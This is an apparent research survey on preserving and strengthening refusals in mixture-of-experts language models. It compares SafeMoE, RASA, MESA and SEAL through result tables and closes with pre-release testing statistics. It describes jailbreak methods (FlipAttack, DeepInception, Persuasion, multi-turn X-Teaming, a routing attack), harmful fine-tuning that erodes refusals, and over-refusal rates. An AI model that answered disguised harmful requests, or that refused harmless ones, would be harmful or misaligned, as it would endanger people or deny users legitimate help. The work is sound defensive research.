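| SafeInstr | 46 / 41 | 11 / 8 | 25 / 21 | 2.0% |
| SaLoRA | 24 / 40 | 28 / 33 | 66 / 74 | 92.4% |
| Antidote | 40 / 44 | 18 / 29 | 70 / 62 | 0.7% |
| SafeDelta | 13 / 33 | 22 / 30 | 47 / 72 | 6.5% |
| SafeMoE | 5 / 17 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 2.1% |

SafeMoE had the lowest score in all six cases, and its task accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning. Its weakest result was on OLMoE trained on database queries, which still gave unsafe answers to 17% of harmful requests. With only 100 test requests, small differences between scores are unreliable, since a score of 5 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. The gaps between SafeMoE and most other methods are much larger than this uncertainty.

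Results were similar on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, after training on the summaries. SafeMoE reduced the score from 80 to 6 on OLMoE, from 33 to 10 on Qwen1.5-MoE and from 83 to 3 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Five larger models were fine-tuned only on 500 harmful examples. This is a harsher test of refusals, but it includes no useful task, so it cannot show whether the models would still learn one. The other scores in the table come from 570 questions in MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

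| Model | Harmfulness: before → ordinary → SafeMoE | MMLU-Redux: before → ordinary → SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 → 84 → 7 | 85.4 → 77.5 → 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 → 67 → 4 | 89.6 → 89.1 → 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 → 83 → 2 | 83.3 → 80.7 → 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 → 79 → 3 | 90.4 → 89.5 → 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 → 78 → 8 | 78.9 → 66.5 → 78.4 |

The protection held on all five models, although they range from one active expert per token in Llama 4 Scout to eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mixtral-8x22B recovered almost all the general ability it had lost in ordinary fine-tuning, while gpt-oss-20b recovered only 2.1 of the 7.9 points it had lost, or about 12 questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the recovery to less overfitting on the harmful data. They did not run the four other methods on these models, so SafeMoE's lead over those methods has been shown only on models of up to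 16 billion parameters.

The SafeMoE paper also did not measure over-refusal, and a model could reach the same low harmfulness score by refusing harmless requests too. This is a concern because SafeMoE sometimes gave the top-ranked experts even more weight on harmful requests than the aligned model had. The paper suggests this may explain why Qwen1.5-MoE became slightly safer than it was at the start.

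### When mixing in safe examples is enough

SafeInstr is the simplest method in the comparison. It needs no access to router scores and works with any training software. It lowered task accuracy by no more than 0.9 points in any of the six cases. It removed over three quarters of the harmfulness that ordinary fine-tuning produced on Qwen1.5-MoE, about two thirds on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and only a quarter to a third on OLMoE.

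The reason for this difference is unknown. The order matches the number of shared experts (four in Qwen1.5-MoE, two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and none in OLMoE), and safe examples might influence the output more reliably through an expert that processes every token. But OLMoE's LoRA matrices also covered only two of the attention projections and had 1.0 million parameters, compared with 3.1 and 3.6 million in the other two models, so training on the safe examples could change less of the model. Three models are too few to separate these explanations.

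The poor results of the other methods depend partly on how Kim and colleagues tuned them. For each method, they chose the least harmful setting that lost at most 1% in task accuracy. On summarization with OLMoE, this gave Antidote a harmfulness score of 40 and an accuracy of 48.7. A stronger setting cut harmfulness to 18 but lowered accuracy to 48.1, just outside the limit. A developer who could accept the extra 0.6-point loss would find Antidote much more effective, though SafeMoE was still better on both measures.

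Kim and colleagues attribute these results to SaLoRA, Antidote and SafeDelta assuming that every parameter is always active, which is not true of an MoE model. This explanation is not convincing for SaLoRA and SafeDelta in these experiments. Both work on the changes made by fine-tuning, and all of those changes were in the attention projections, which process every token in an MoE model just as in a dense one. The explanation could apply to Antidote, which may also remove parameters in the experts.

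The comparison leaves out some newer methods, such as adaptive regularisation, which is not specific to MoE models. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, this method kept unsafe answers to between 1% and 9% when up to 9% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. One of the models tested was the dense Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It is not known whether the method would work as well on an MoE model, and testing it on one would show how much a method gains from dealing with routing directly.

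### Does routing drift cause the loss of refusals?

SafeMoE is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is, because the method intervenes on routing scores and harmfulness falls. However, the intervention changes more than the choice of experts.

In the LoRA runs, the routers and experts stayed frozen, so the penalty could act only by adjusting attention. It pushed the hidden state at each router back towards its original value in the directions that affect the router's scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each router's scores depend on at most 128 of the hidden state's 2,048 directions, one per expert. Those directions may well carry information about harmfulness that later layers use whichever experts run. If so, SafeMoE could preserve refusals by preserving that information, and the stable routing would be a side effect.

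The full-parameter run on OLMoE is stronger evidence, because the harmful examples could change every expert directly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 0 to 58. With the penalty, the score rose only to 2, and task accuracy was slightly higher (51.0 compared with 50.4). If fine-tuning had mainly destroyed what the experts had learned about refusing, keeping the router scores in place should not have helped so much. But the penalty also updated the experts and attention layers below each router, so the ambiguity about the hidden states remains, and the result comes from one model on one task.

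Kim, Song and colleagues describe a more direct test in *SafeMoE*, the slides for their conference talk. They gave a fine-tuned model the routing weights of the initial model, without retraining, and harmfulness fell. This is essentially the trial recommended at the end of the previous section, and it supports a causal role for routing because the fine-tuned weights stay as they are. The slides show the reduction in a chart but don't state its size, which is needed to tell whether routing is a main cause or a minor one.

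However, routing drift is not necessary for refusals to fail. In the RASET paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that a model's safety behaviour can change with little change in its routing, and the dense models above lose their refusals without having a router. In the RASA experiments on jailbreaks, Liang and colleagues found that neither training only the router nor training only the selected experts was enough for robust refusals, which suggests that both matter.

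In the self-published manuscript *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), Fang (2026) replaced the learned routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B with random expert choices, and refusals fell from 100% to 8.4%. Fang concludes that alignment resides in the router and not in individual experts. But random routing would probably disrupt most of what the model can do, because it sends every token to experts that weren't trained to process it. The drop in refusals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and fine-tuning changes routing far less than randomizing it does.

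Drift probably contributes to the loss of refusals in these models, alongside changes that would also occur in a dense model. How much each contributes probably depends on the model and on which parameters the developer trains.

### Are MoE models more fragile than dense ones?

Kim and colleagues call the dependence on routing a vulnerability of MoE models, and their figures show that these models can lose refusals quickly. But they did not fine-tune a dense model for comparison, and it might have lost just as many refusals under the same training.

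The closest comparison of dense and MoE models suggests the opposite. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) fine-tuned both kinds of model on three mathematics datasets and tested them on HEx-PHI. The MoE models gave fewer misaligned answers after fine-tuning on each dataset. The paper leaves the reason to future work, and it covers only mathematics data and one test of harmfulness. *MoE-RBench* (2024) found that MoE models beat dense ones on classification data unlike their training data, but this measures general robustness rather than whether refusals survive fine-tuning.

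Comparing the safety of MoE and dense models is difficult partly because it is unclear which dense model is a fair match. Fang compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, with the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token, without fine-tuning either. One type of jailbreak succeeded 6.9% of the time on the MoE model and 17.7% on the dense one, and another succeeded 20% and 44% of the time, respectively. In *SAFEx*, the same MoE model was more vulnerable than the dense Qwen3-32B, which has a similar total size. The two studies used different jailbreaks, but we would expect this pattern if larger dense models resist jailbreaks better.

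In emergent misalignment, a broader failure than lost refusals, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B and found less of it in the sparser models. However, each model comes from a different developer, so differences in their original training could explain the result.

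In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models showed emergent misalignment consistently. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models above 200 billion parameters, which use MoE layers. Severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67). Very large open models are now mostly MoE models, so size and architecture are hard to separate in this sample. It is therefore unproven that MoE models are more fragile than dense ones under fine-tuning. Testing this would require dense and MoE models with the same pretraining data and safety training, compared once at equal active parameters and once at equal total parameters.

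### Protecting refusals in an ordinary fine-tuning run

Given this evidence, measures that work for any architecture are a sensible place to start. Adding safe examples increases training time by about 2% and sometimes solves most of the problem. Saving checkpoints and testing refusals on each one also adds little time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided this in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Where a service gave no access to checkpoints, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. These results concern emergent misalignment, however. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that refusals can fail within the first 100 examples, so the first checkpoint should come early.

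If refusals still fall and restoring the original routing brings many of them back, the natural next step is a drift penalty. It can be used alongside safe examples, although Kim and colleagues did not test this. Adding harmful requests to the penalty set improved protection, and the extra time grew roughly in proportion to their number. The set should cover the subjects where refusals are weakest. In the three smaller models they tested, fine-tuning damaged refusals most on fraud and privacy.

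The penalty also has gaps that a developer has to cover in other ways:

- It does not detect expert swaps caused by changes in the selection offsets, so those should stay frozen.
- It applies to the last token of the request. A reasoning model that decides whether to refuse hundreds of tokens later could drift during its reasoning without any penalty.
- It preserves the routing of the model it starts from, including any routing that leads to unsafe answers.

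SafeMoE also protects a model only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it. Kim and colleagues had in mind a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, which can apply the penalty to every customer's job, including jobs with harmful examples hidden in the data. With open weights, whoever downloads the model controls the training and can leave the penalty out.

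## Training the model to refuse more reliably

If a model already answers disguised harmful requests, preserving its refusals is not enough. Liang and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak on released models: FlipAttack, which disguises the characters of a request; DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested stories; and Persuasion, which argues for an answer. Only 4% to 9% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers were harmless, compared with 10% to 47% of OLMoE's.

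Improving these figures takes more safety training, and the developer of an MoE model has to decide which parts of the model to train. RASA trains the experts that jailbreaks activate and then the router. MESA trains the router together with experts that the model uses moderately often, and SEAL trains only the shared experts.

### Alignment shortcuts

The simplest approach is full fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts paired with refusals. On OLMoE, it raised harmlessness, the share of jailbreak prompts that receive a safe answer, to 99% or 100%. Liang and colleagues suspected that part of this gain came from an alignment shortcut. Training can reduce the loss by routing these prompts to experts that already produce refusals, while the experts that produced the harmful answers change little. A new jailbreak that reached those experts could then succeed.

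To test this, they ran the jailbreak prompts through the original model and recorded which experts each layer used. They then gave the fine-tuned model the same prompts, forcing it to use the recorded experts while reading but letting it select its own once it began to write. If the original experts had learned to refuse, restoring the old routing should have made little difference.

| Jailbreak | Original OLMoE | Full fine-tuning: own → restored routing | RASA: own → restored routing |
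|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% → 61% | 100% → 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% → 54% | 100% → 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% → 55% | 100% → 96% |

For full fine-tuning, restoring the routing removed 73% of the gain on FlipAttack, 51% on DeepInception and 59% on Persuasion. The rest of the gain remained, so the training had also changed what the experts or attention layers computed. On Mixtral-8x7B, restoring the routing lowered harmlessness by a similar amount, about 40 percentage points.

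The comparison with RASA is not entirely fair, because restoring the original routing disturbed the fully fine-tuned model much more. RASA deliberately keeps routing close to the original, whereas full fine-tuning moved it five to nine times as far, measured by KL divergence, and the model's weights had adapted to the new routing. Forcing an equally large but unrelated routing change on both models would show how much of the drop comes from disruption alone.

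Full fine-tuning reduced the use of jailbreak-activated experts by only 15% to 18%, compared with 5% to 7% for RASA. The test shows that much of the safety gain depended on the new routing, but it does not rule out that the old experts also learned something.

### How RASA trains the experts and the router

RASA starts from the same pairs of plain and disguised requests that Liang and colleagues use to find jailbreak-activated experts. It then repeats four steps, for three rounds in these experiments:

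1. It keeps a pair only if the current model still refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one.
2. It selects the experts whose use rises most on the disguised versions, by the score $\Delta_i$ described earlier.
3. It freezes everything else, including the router, and trains the selected experts to answer the disguised requests with refusals. Another language model writes varied refusals so that the experts do not just memorise one phrase.
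4. It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised requests more like plain ones.

The loss for the last step is

$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}}\;\|\;\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{disguised}}\bigr)$$

where $\bar p^{(l)}$ is the router's average probability for each expert in layer $l$ over a batch. Because the loss compares averages, a single disguised request can still take a very different route from its plain version if other requests offset the difference.

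When the training set included all three jailbreaks, RASA made almost every answer harmless:

| Test | OLMoE, before → after | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack, harmless answers | 47% → 100% | 4% → 100% |
| DeepInception, harmless answers | 10% → 100% | 4% → 100% |
| Persuasion, harmless answers | 24% → 98% | 9% → 100% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 62% → 71% | 94% → 92% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 38% → 42% | 74% → 81% |
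| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 17% → 24% | 5% → 24% |

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was slightly stricter on OLMoE's answers and rated 93% to 96% of them harmless. Liang and colleagues do not regard the higher scores in mathematics and knowledge as real improvements, since RASA uses no general training data.

Training on one kind of jailbreak gave little reliable protection against the others. Across the two models, harmlessness rose in six of the 12 combinations of training jailbreak and unseen jailbreak and fell in the other six, although Liang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent. After training on all three kinds, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 87% to 99% of jailbreaks built from new harmful requests. Those jailbreaks were of the same three kinds, so they do not test how RASA handles new kinds.

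Most of the gain comes from training the experts. On OLMoE, expert training without the router step gave 88% to 100% harmlessness on the jailbreak used in training. Router training alone gave 8% on DeepInception and 18% on FlipAttack, where the original model scored 47%. The router step helped limit over-refusal in some runs. Omitting it raised refusals of harmless requests by 12 points in one OLMoE run but made no difference in another.

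### Which experts RASA trains

RASA ranks the experts of all layers together and trains roughly the top 96 to 160 of OLMoE's 1,024. Its settings call for training 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but that figure is an average across the 16 layers, equal to 6 to 10 of the 64 experts in each. The selected experts are concentrated in the early layers, and most layers contribute none.

Because the selection changes from batch to batch, RASA came close to training every expert in the first four layers over a whole run.

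Liang and colleagues compared training experts selected by their scores with training an equal number of randomly chosen experts. The random experts worked just as well on the jailbreak used in training but caused much more over-refusal. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to their selection method, but it could also come from depth, since random experts are spread over all the layers. A useful control would be to train experts in the same layers as the selected ones, without choosing them by score.

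Two further tests support the choice of experts less than they seem to. In an OLMoE model trained with RASA, restoring the selected experts' original weights cut harmlessness from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts left it at 92%. But training had changed only the selected experts, so restoring them necessarily undid most of the training, while most of the random experts already had their original weights.

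In the more informative reverse test, copying the trained experts into the original model raised harmlessness from 10% to 74%. Since the original router was still in place, the experts must have learned to refuse without relying on the new routing. Liang and colleagues also selected experts with integrated gradients, a slower method that estimates each expert's influence on the output. It picked many of the same experts, and training them gave nearly the same harmlessness.

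### Over-refusal and multi-turn attacks

A model that refuses every request would score 100% on harmlessness. Some of the comparison models came close to doing this, as their refusals of harmless XSTest requests show:

| Model and jailbreak used in training | RASA | Random experts | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, FlipAttack | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| OLMoE, DeepInception | 12% | 84% | 100% |
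| OLMoE, Persuasion | 24% | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlipAttack | 12% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepInception | 9% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Persuasion | 16% | 59% | 97% |

The figures for random experts and full fine-tuning come from adding the published differences to RASA's scores. Before training, OLMoE refused 17% of these requests and Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 5%.

Blanket refusal also explains some of the apparent protection against new jailbreaks. After full fine-tuning on FlipAttack alone, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 100% of DeepInception prompts and 98% of Persuasion prompts, but it also refused 72% of harmless requests. With RASA, it refused 12% but remained vulnerable to both jailbreaks.

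RASA achieves a better balance than full fine-tuning when the training data covers all three jailbreaks, but the comparison is unfair if the full fine-tuning runs used only RASA's refusal data, without the harmless examples that developers usually mix in. Full fine-tuning on a balanced dataset would be a stronger baseline.

RASA also protected OLMoE better than full fine-tuning did against an attack that searched for wording that would avoid the trained experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This result supports the shortcut hypothesis more directly than the restored routing does, because the attacker can change only the prompt. Liang and colleagues tested only one such attack on one model.

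Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation whose earlier turns may look innocent. Liang and colleagues trained RASA on successful attacks from MHJ, a collection of human-written jailbreak conversations. Harmlessness on held-out conversations rose from 18% to 68% on OLMoE and from 6% to 76% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. After training, over-refusal was 14% on OLMoE and 12% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

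The gains were smaller against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack and adapt it to the model's answers. The share of harmless results rose from 0% with the original OLMoE to 20% with ordinary RASA, and to 45–55% with a version that selects experts using the whole conversation. Liang and colleagues do not know whether the remaining failures come from routing or from experts that need more training.

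### How MESA spreads safety over more experts

RASA focuses on experts linked to successful jailbreaks, while MESA is designed to make refusals depend on more experts. Sun and colleagues worry that if only a few experts handle refusals, a jailbreak or a routing change can bypass them. MESA therefore searches for other experts that can be trained to refuse with little harm to the model's abilities.

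It first ranks experts by how often they run on a sample of 500 safety examples and 500 general ones. With $f = 0$ for the most-used expert and $f = 100$ for the least-used one, the cost of choosing an expert is

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, $\alpha$ is 20 and the cost function is lowest at rank 20. Its value is 1.3 times the minimum at the very top, 1.5 times in the middle, and 23 times at rank 90. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, $\alpha$ is 10, which moves the minimum to about rank 27 and doubles the value at the top. Sun and colleagues call this preferred range the "shoulder" in the slides for their conference talk. In practice, the function mostly excludes rarely used experts.

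Sun and colleagues give two reasons for excluding rarely used experts. The first is that sending more tokens to a rare expert requires a larger change to the router. Their lower bound on this change grows as $p^{-1/2}$, where $p$ is the probability that the expert is used, so the bound is ten times as high for an expert used 0.1% of the time as for one used 10% of the time.

The second reason is that training a rare expert may do more damage to general abilities. The proof assumes that the loss becomes sharply more sensitive to changes in an expert's weights as the expert becomes rarer. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption, so the evidence for the conclusion comes from experiments.

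The next step uses optimal transport, a way of moving from one distribution to another at low cost. MESA computes a plan $\pi$ that assigns a share of the safety work to each expert in each layer:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \Bigl[\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)\Bigr]$$

$P$ is the original pattern of expert use, and the plan must keep certain totals fixed. The first term favours experts with low cost, the second keeps the plan close to the original pattern, and $\varepsilon$ sets the balance between them. MESA then trains the experts with the largest shares in the plan, the top 15% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the top 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

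The router has to send harmful requests to these experts, so MESA also calculates a target for each such input:

$$\pi_i^*(x) \propto P_i(x)\,e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$$

In the four-expert example from the first section, the router's probabilities were 0.43, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.06. Suppose $C_i/\varepsilon$ is 0.3 for the first two experts, 0 for the third and 3 for the fourth. The target probabilities become 0.42, 0.25, 0.33 and less than 0.01, so expert 3 replaces expert 2 in the top two. For ordinary inputs, MESA sets the cost to zero, so the target is the original routing.

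The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma L_{\text{OT}}$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ teaches safe answers, $L_{\text{OT}}$ is the KL divergence between the target routing and the current routing, and $\gamma$ is 1 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### MESA compared with SFT and GRPO

The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two jailbreak sets, WildJailbreak and Strata, and accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU). Stair-SFT is SFT on examples that include reasoning steps.

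| Model and method | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.40 | 70.50 | 55.95 | 42.07 | 54.11 |
| SFT | 77.70 | 92.00 | 16.15 | 31.10 | 53.71 |
| Stair-SFT | 77.90 | 92.50 | 16.38 | 30.49 | 53.71 |
| GRPO | 44.10 | 64.00 | 59.06 | 37.80 | 54.14 |
| MESA | 90.90 | 95.00 | 66.11 | 42.07 | 53.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.30 | 88.00 | 96.66 | 92.07 | 80.15 |
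| SFT | 95.00 | 88.50 | 65.58 | 89.02 | 78.04 |
| Stair-SFT | 62.65 | 94.00 | 93.78 | 85.98 | 78.94 |
| GRPO | 94.40 | 96.00 | 96.36 | 88.42 | 79.92 |
| MESA | 97.65 | 99.00 | 96.44 | 94.51 | 79.31 |

The paper's introduction attributes the 90.90 to Strata, but two of its results tables put it under WildJailbreak, so the introduction is almost certainly wrong.

On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA improved safety more than SFT did and raised the GSM8K score. GRPO preserved mathematical ability without improving safety, perhaps partly because it changed the model less. Its learning rate was a twentieth of SFT's, and Sun and colleagues tested it after 90 updates, compared with 500 for SFT.

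The case for MESA is weaker on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it scored only about three points higher than GRPO on the two jailbreak sets. MESA also lowered accuracy on MBPP+, another coding test, from 75.60% to 69.40%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 76.00%. A team that already runs RL could reasonably start with GRPO on a model like this.

The lack of a dense comparison matters because the drop in mathematics after SFT may come partly from the training data. Half of the 30,000 examples were general instructions, but the answers contained no explicit reasoning, which could teach a model to skip the steps it needs for GSM8K. Stair-SFT kept Qwen3-30B-A3B's GSM8K score at 93.78, compared with 65.58 for ordinary SFT, but it did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU hardly changed in any of these runs, so the models kept most of their general knowledge.

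MESA computes its SFT loss only on the safety examples. It uses the general examples to keep routing stable, without training the model on their answers.

Tests of MESA's separate parts suggest that the data explains only part of the result. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training all the experts cut the GSM8K score to 8.33, while training only the selected ones left it at 51.48. Training the router too raised it to 61.00, and the complete method reached 66.11. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the corresponding scores were 31.23, 36.69, 49.20 and 96.44. The largest gain on Qwen3-30B-A3B came from the last step, which suggests that holding the router to its targets matters more for that model than the choice of experts.

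The transport plan itself may matter less than the preference for moderately used experts. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, choosing middle-ranked experts directly gave a GSM8K score of 59.00 and a WildJailbreak score of 79.15, compared with 61.00 and 83.05 for the transport plan. When Sun and colleagues repeated MESA with three different samples for ranking the experts, its WildJailbreak score varied with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the 4-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

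They also tried F-SOUR, an attack that manipulates routing directly, on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It never succeeded after either MESA or ordinary SFT, but it succeeded 22.73% of the time after GRPO and 15.38% after the SAFEx paper's training method. The SFT result seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning relies on routing. However, the two studies used different models, data and attacks, so a large shortcut in OLMoE does not mean that every fully fine-tuned model has one.

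### SEAL: training the shared experts

SEAL applies DPO only to the shared experts because a jailbreak cannot bypass them by changing the routing. Meng and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA matrices for these experts on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers, making three passes through the data.

The middle three columns show the percentage of requests that each model complied with, so lower is better. For the fourth column, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned both the original and the SEAL-trained models on 300 harmful examples. The last column is the average score on five general tests.

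| Model, original → SEAL | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

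SEAL worked well on plain harmful requests and reduced general ability only slightly, but jailbreaks still succeeded at rates of 24% to 58%. The test was harder than RASA's because SEAL's preference data came from a different source than the jailbreaks, whereas RASA was trained on the same types of jailbreak used in its test.

Harmful fine-tuning undid most of the improvement on DeepSeekMoE-16B, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 8.5% to 86.5%. After the same attack, every model was still safer with SEAL than without it, and the difference was largest for GLM-4.7-Flash. An always-active expert can keep contributing to refusals after routing changes, but fine-tuning can change that expert too.

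A variant called SEAL++ tries to protect neurons that already respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. For a LoRA update $BA$, it adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|B_mA_m(I-C_m)\right\|_F^2$$

where $M$ is the number of shared-expert modules and $I-C_m$ keeps only the parts of the update that affect those neurons. The penalty makes large changes there costly, so DPO has to learn mainly through the others. Its benefit was inconsistent. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B complied with 33.8% of requests with SEAL++ and 47.1% with SEAL, but on GLM-4.7-Flash SEAL++ did worse, at 58.5% compared with 48.9%.

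Shared experts can also be too small to account for much of the safety behaviour. Meng and colleagues disabled neurons linked to refusals in the routed experts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose shared expert is only 512 wide. The original model then complied with 5.9% of plain harmful requests and 38.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 13.2% and 49.1% for the SEAL-trained model. Meng and colleagues suggest that training the shared expert disturbed activity patterns in the routed experts that had supported refusals.

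Meng and colleagues compared training the shared expert with training routed experts by applying the SEAL++ procedure to three routed experts per layer in Qwen1.5-MoE, keeping the number of trainable parameters similar. The model complied with 22.2% of plain harmful requests after routed-expert training, compared with 13.1% after shared-expert training. Training both lowered this to 8.2%. However, the model complied with more jailbreaks after training both (61.8%) than after training the shared expert alone (56.5%).

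The paper's abstract misleadingly reports an attack success rate of 4.8% when SEAL is combined with "router-level defenses". The figure comes from training shared and routed experts together, then disabling neurons in both and testing with plain harmful requests. The router was not trained. Later in the paper, Meng and colleagues describe testing SEAL with methods that protect the router as future work. SEAL and such methods could work together because they change different parameters, but this has not been shown.

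### Comparing the results

SafeMoE, the drift penalty from the previous section, did poorly when Liang and colleagues used it as a baseline for RASA. Harmlessness on the three jailbreaks rose only from 10–47% to 18–53% on OLMoE, and from 4–9% to 8–13% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is little evidence of how well SafeMoE does its intended job, which is to keep the routing of harmful requests close to that of the starting model. These starting models already answered most of the jailbreaks, and SafeMoE has no mechanism for teaching them to refuse.

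The same experiment does support the earlier concern about over-refusal. After SafeMoE training, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 23% of harmless requests, up from 5%, which is almost as many as with RASA.

The published scores don't show which of the three main methods works best. Liang and colleagues found that 4% to 9% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's original answers to jailbreaks were harmless, while Sun and colleagues reported 75% and 88% for the same model family on their two sets, so RASA had far more room to improve. The studies also used different judges, and Meng and colleagues counted unclear answers as safe, which could raise a damaged model's score. The table shows each method on a model of 30 to 35 billion parameters. Safety scores are percentages of safe or non-compliant answers to jailbreaks, and the dash marks a missing figure.

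| Method and model | Safety | General ability | Over-refusal | Parameters trained | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASA on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4–9 → 100 | GSM8K 94 → 92; MMLU 74 → 81 | 5% → 24% | About 12–17% of experts per batch, plus routers | 47 billion |
| MESA on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.3 → 97.7 | GSM8K 96.7 → 96.4; MBPP+ 75.6 → 69.4 | Not measured | 10% of experts, plus routers | 30.5 billion |
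| SEAL on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.1 → 76.0 | Average of five tests 69.6 → 69.2 | – | 0.06% of all parameters | 35 billion |

A fair comparison would start from one model and one dataset and tune every method to the same limit on over-refusal before comparing jailbreak scores. It would also include GRPO and ordinary SFT with harmless examples.

Training a model to give useful but safe answers could also reduce blanket refusals. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to give relevant information while leaving out dangerous details. Their method shares the name SafeMoE with Kim and colleagues' drift penalty, but it is unrelated and adds LoRA experts to dense models.

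## Testing the model before release

Testing starts with the original model, because some released models answer many harmful requests before anyone fine-tunes them. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) found that Moonlight-16B gave unsafe answers to 37% of plain harmful requests, compared with 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without this baseline, a developer could blame fine-tuning for unsafe answers the model already gave.

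The fine-tuned model then gets the same requests under the same settings. None of these requests should share an aim with a training example, because putting a training request in a new disguise tests little that is new. Liang and colleagues therefore split their data by aim. They kept 100 aims out of training and used a separate collection, StrongREJECT, as a second test.

### Five tests and when to stop

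| Test | What it catches | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Refusals lost in training | The harmfulness score may have risen by more than a margin set in advance |
| Disguised harmful requests | Refusals that depend on how a request is worded | The same, checked separately for each kind of disguise |
| Harmless look-alikes | Over-refusal | The model refuses clearly more of them than before |
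| General ability | Damage to knowledge, reasoning or coherence | The loss exceeds what the developer agreed to accept |
| Target task | Fine-tuning that did not work | No clear gain over the starting model |

The developer should read the tests together, because a model that refuses everything passes the first two and one that has lost its refusals passes the third. The margins depend on the product, so the developer should set them before seeing any results. If the starting model is very unsafe, the tests also need an absolute limit, because the tuned model could match that baseline and still be unsafe.

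A result of "no significant difference" is not enough to pass, because a small test would find no significant difference between almost any two models. A stricter rule is to estimate a range for the increase in harmfulness and require its upper end to stay below the margin. Potraghloo and colleagues used a margin of 3 percentage points. In one comparison on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the harmfulness score rose by 2.6 points, but the model still failed because the range extended past 3 points.

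### How many requests are enough

Many safety papers use 100 harmful requests. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers is unsafe, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true rate of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Unsafe answers out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 4% |
| 5 | 2% to 11% |
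| 8 | 4% to 15% |
| 62 | 52% to 71% |

A model that scores 5 is clearly safer than one that scores 62, but 100 requests are too few to distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 8. A developer would need about 1,060 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 8%.

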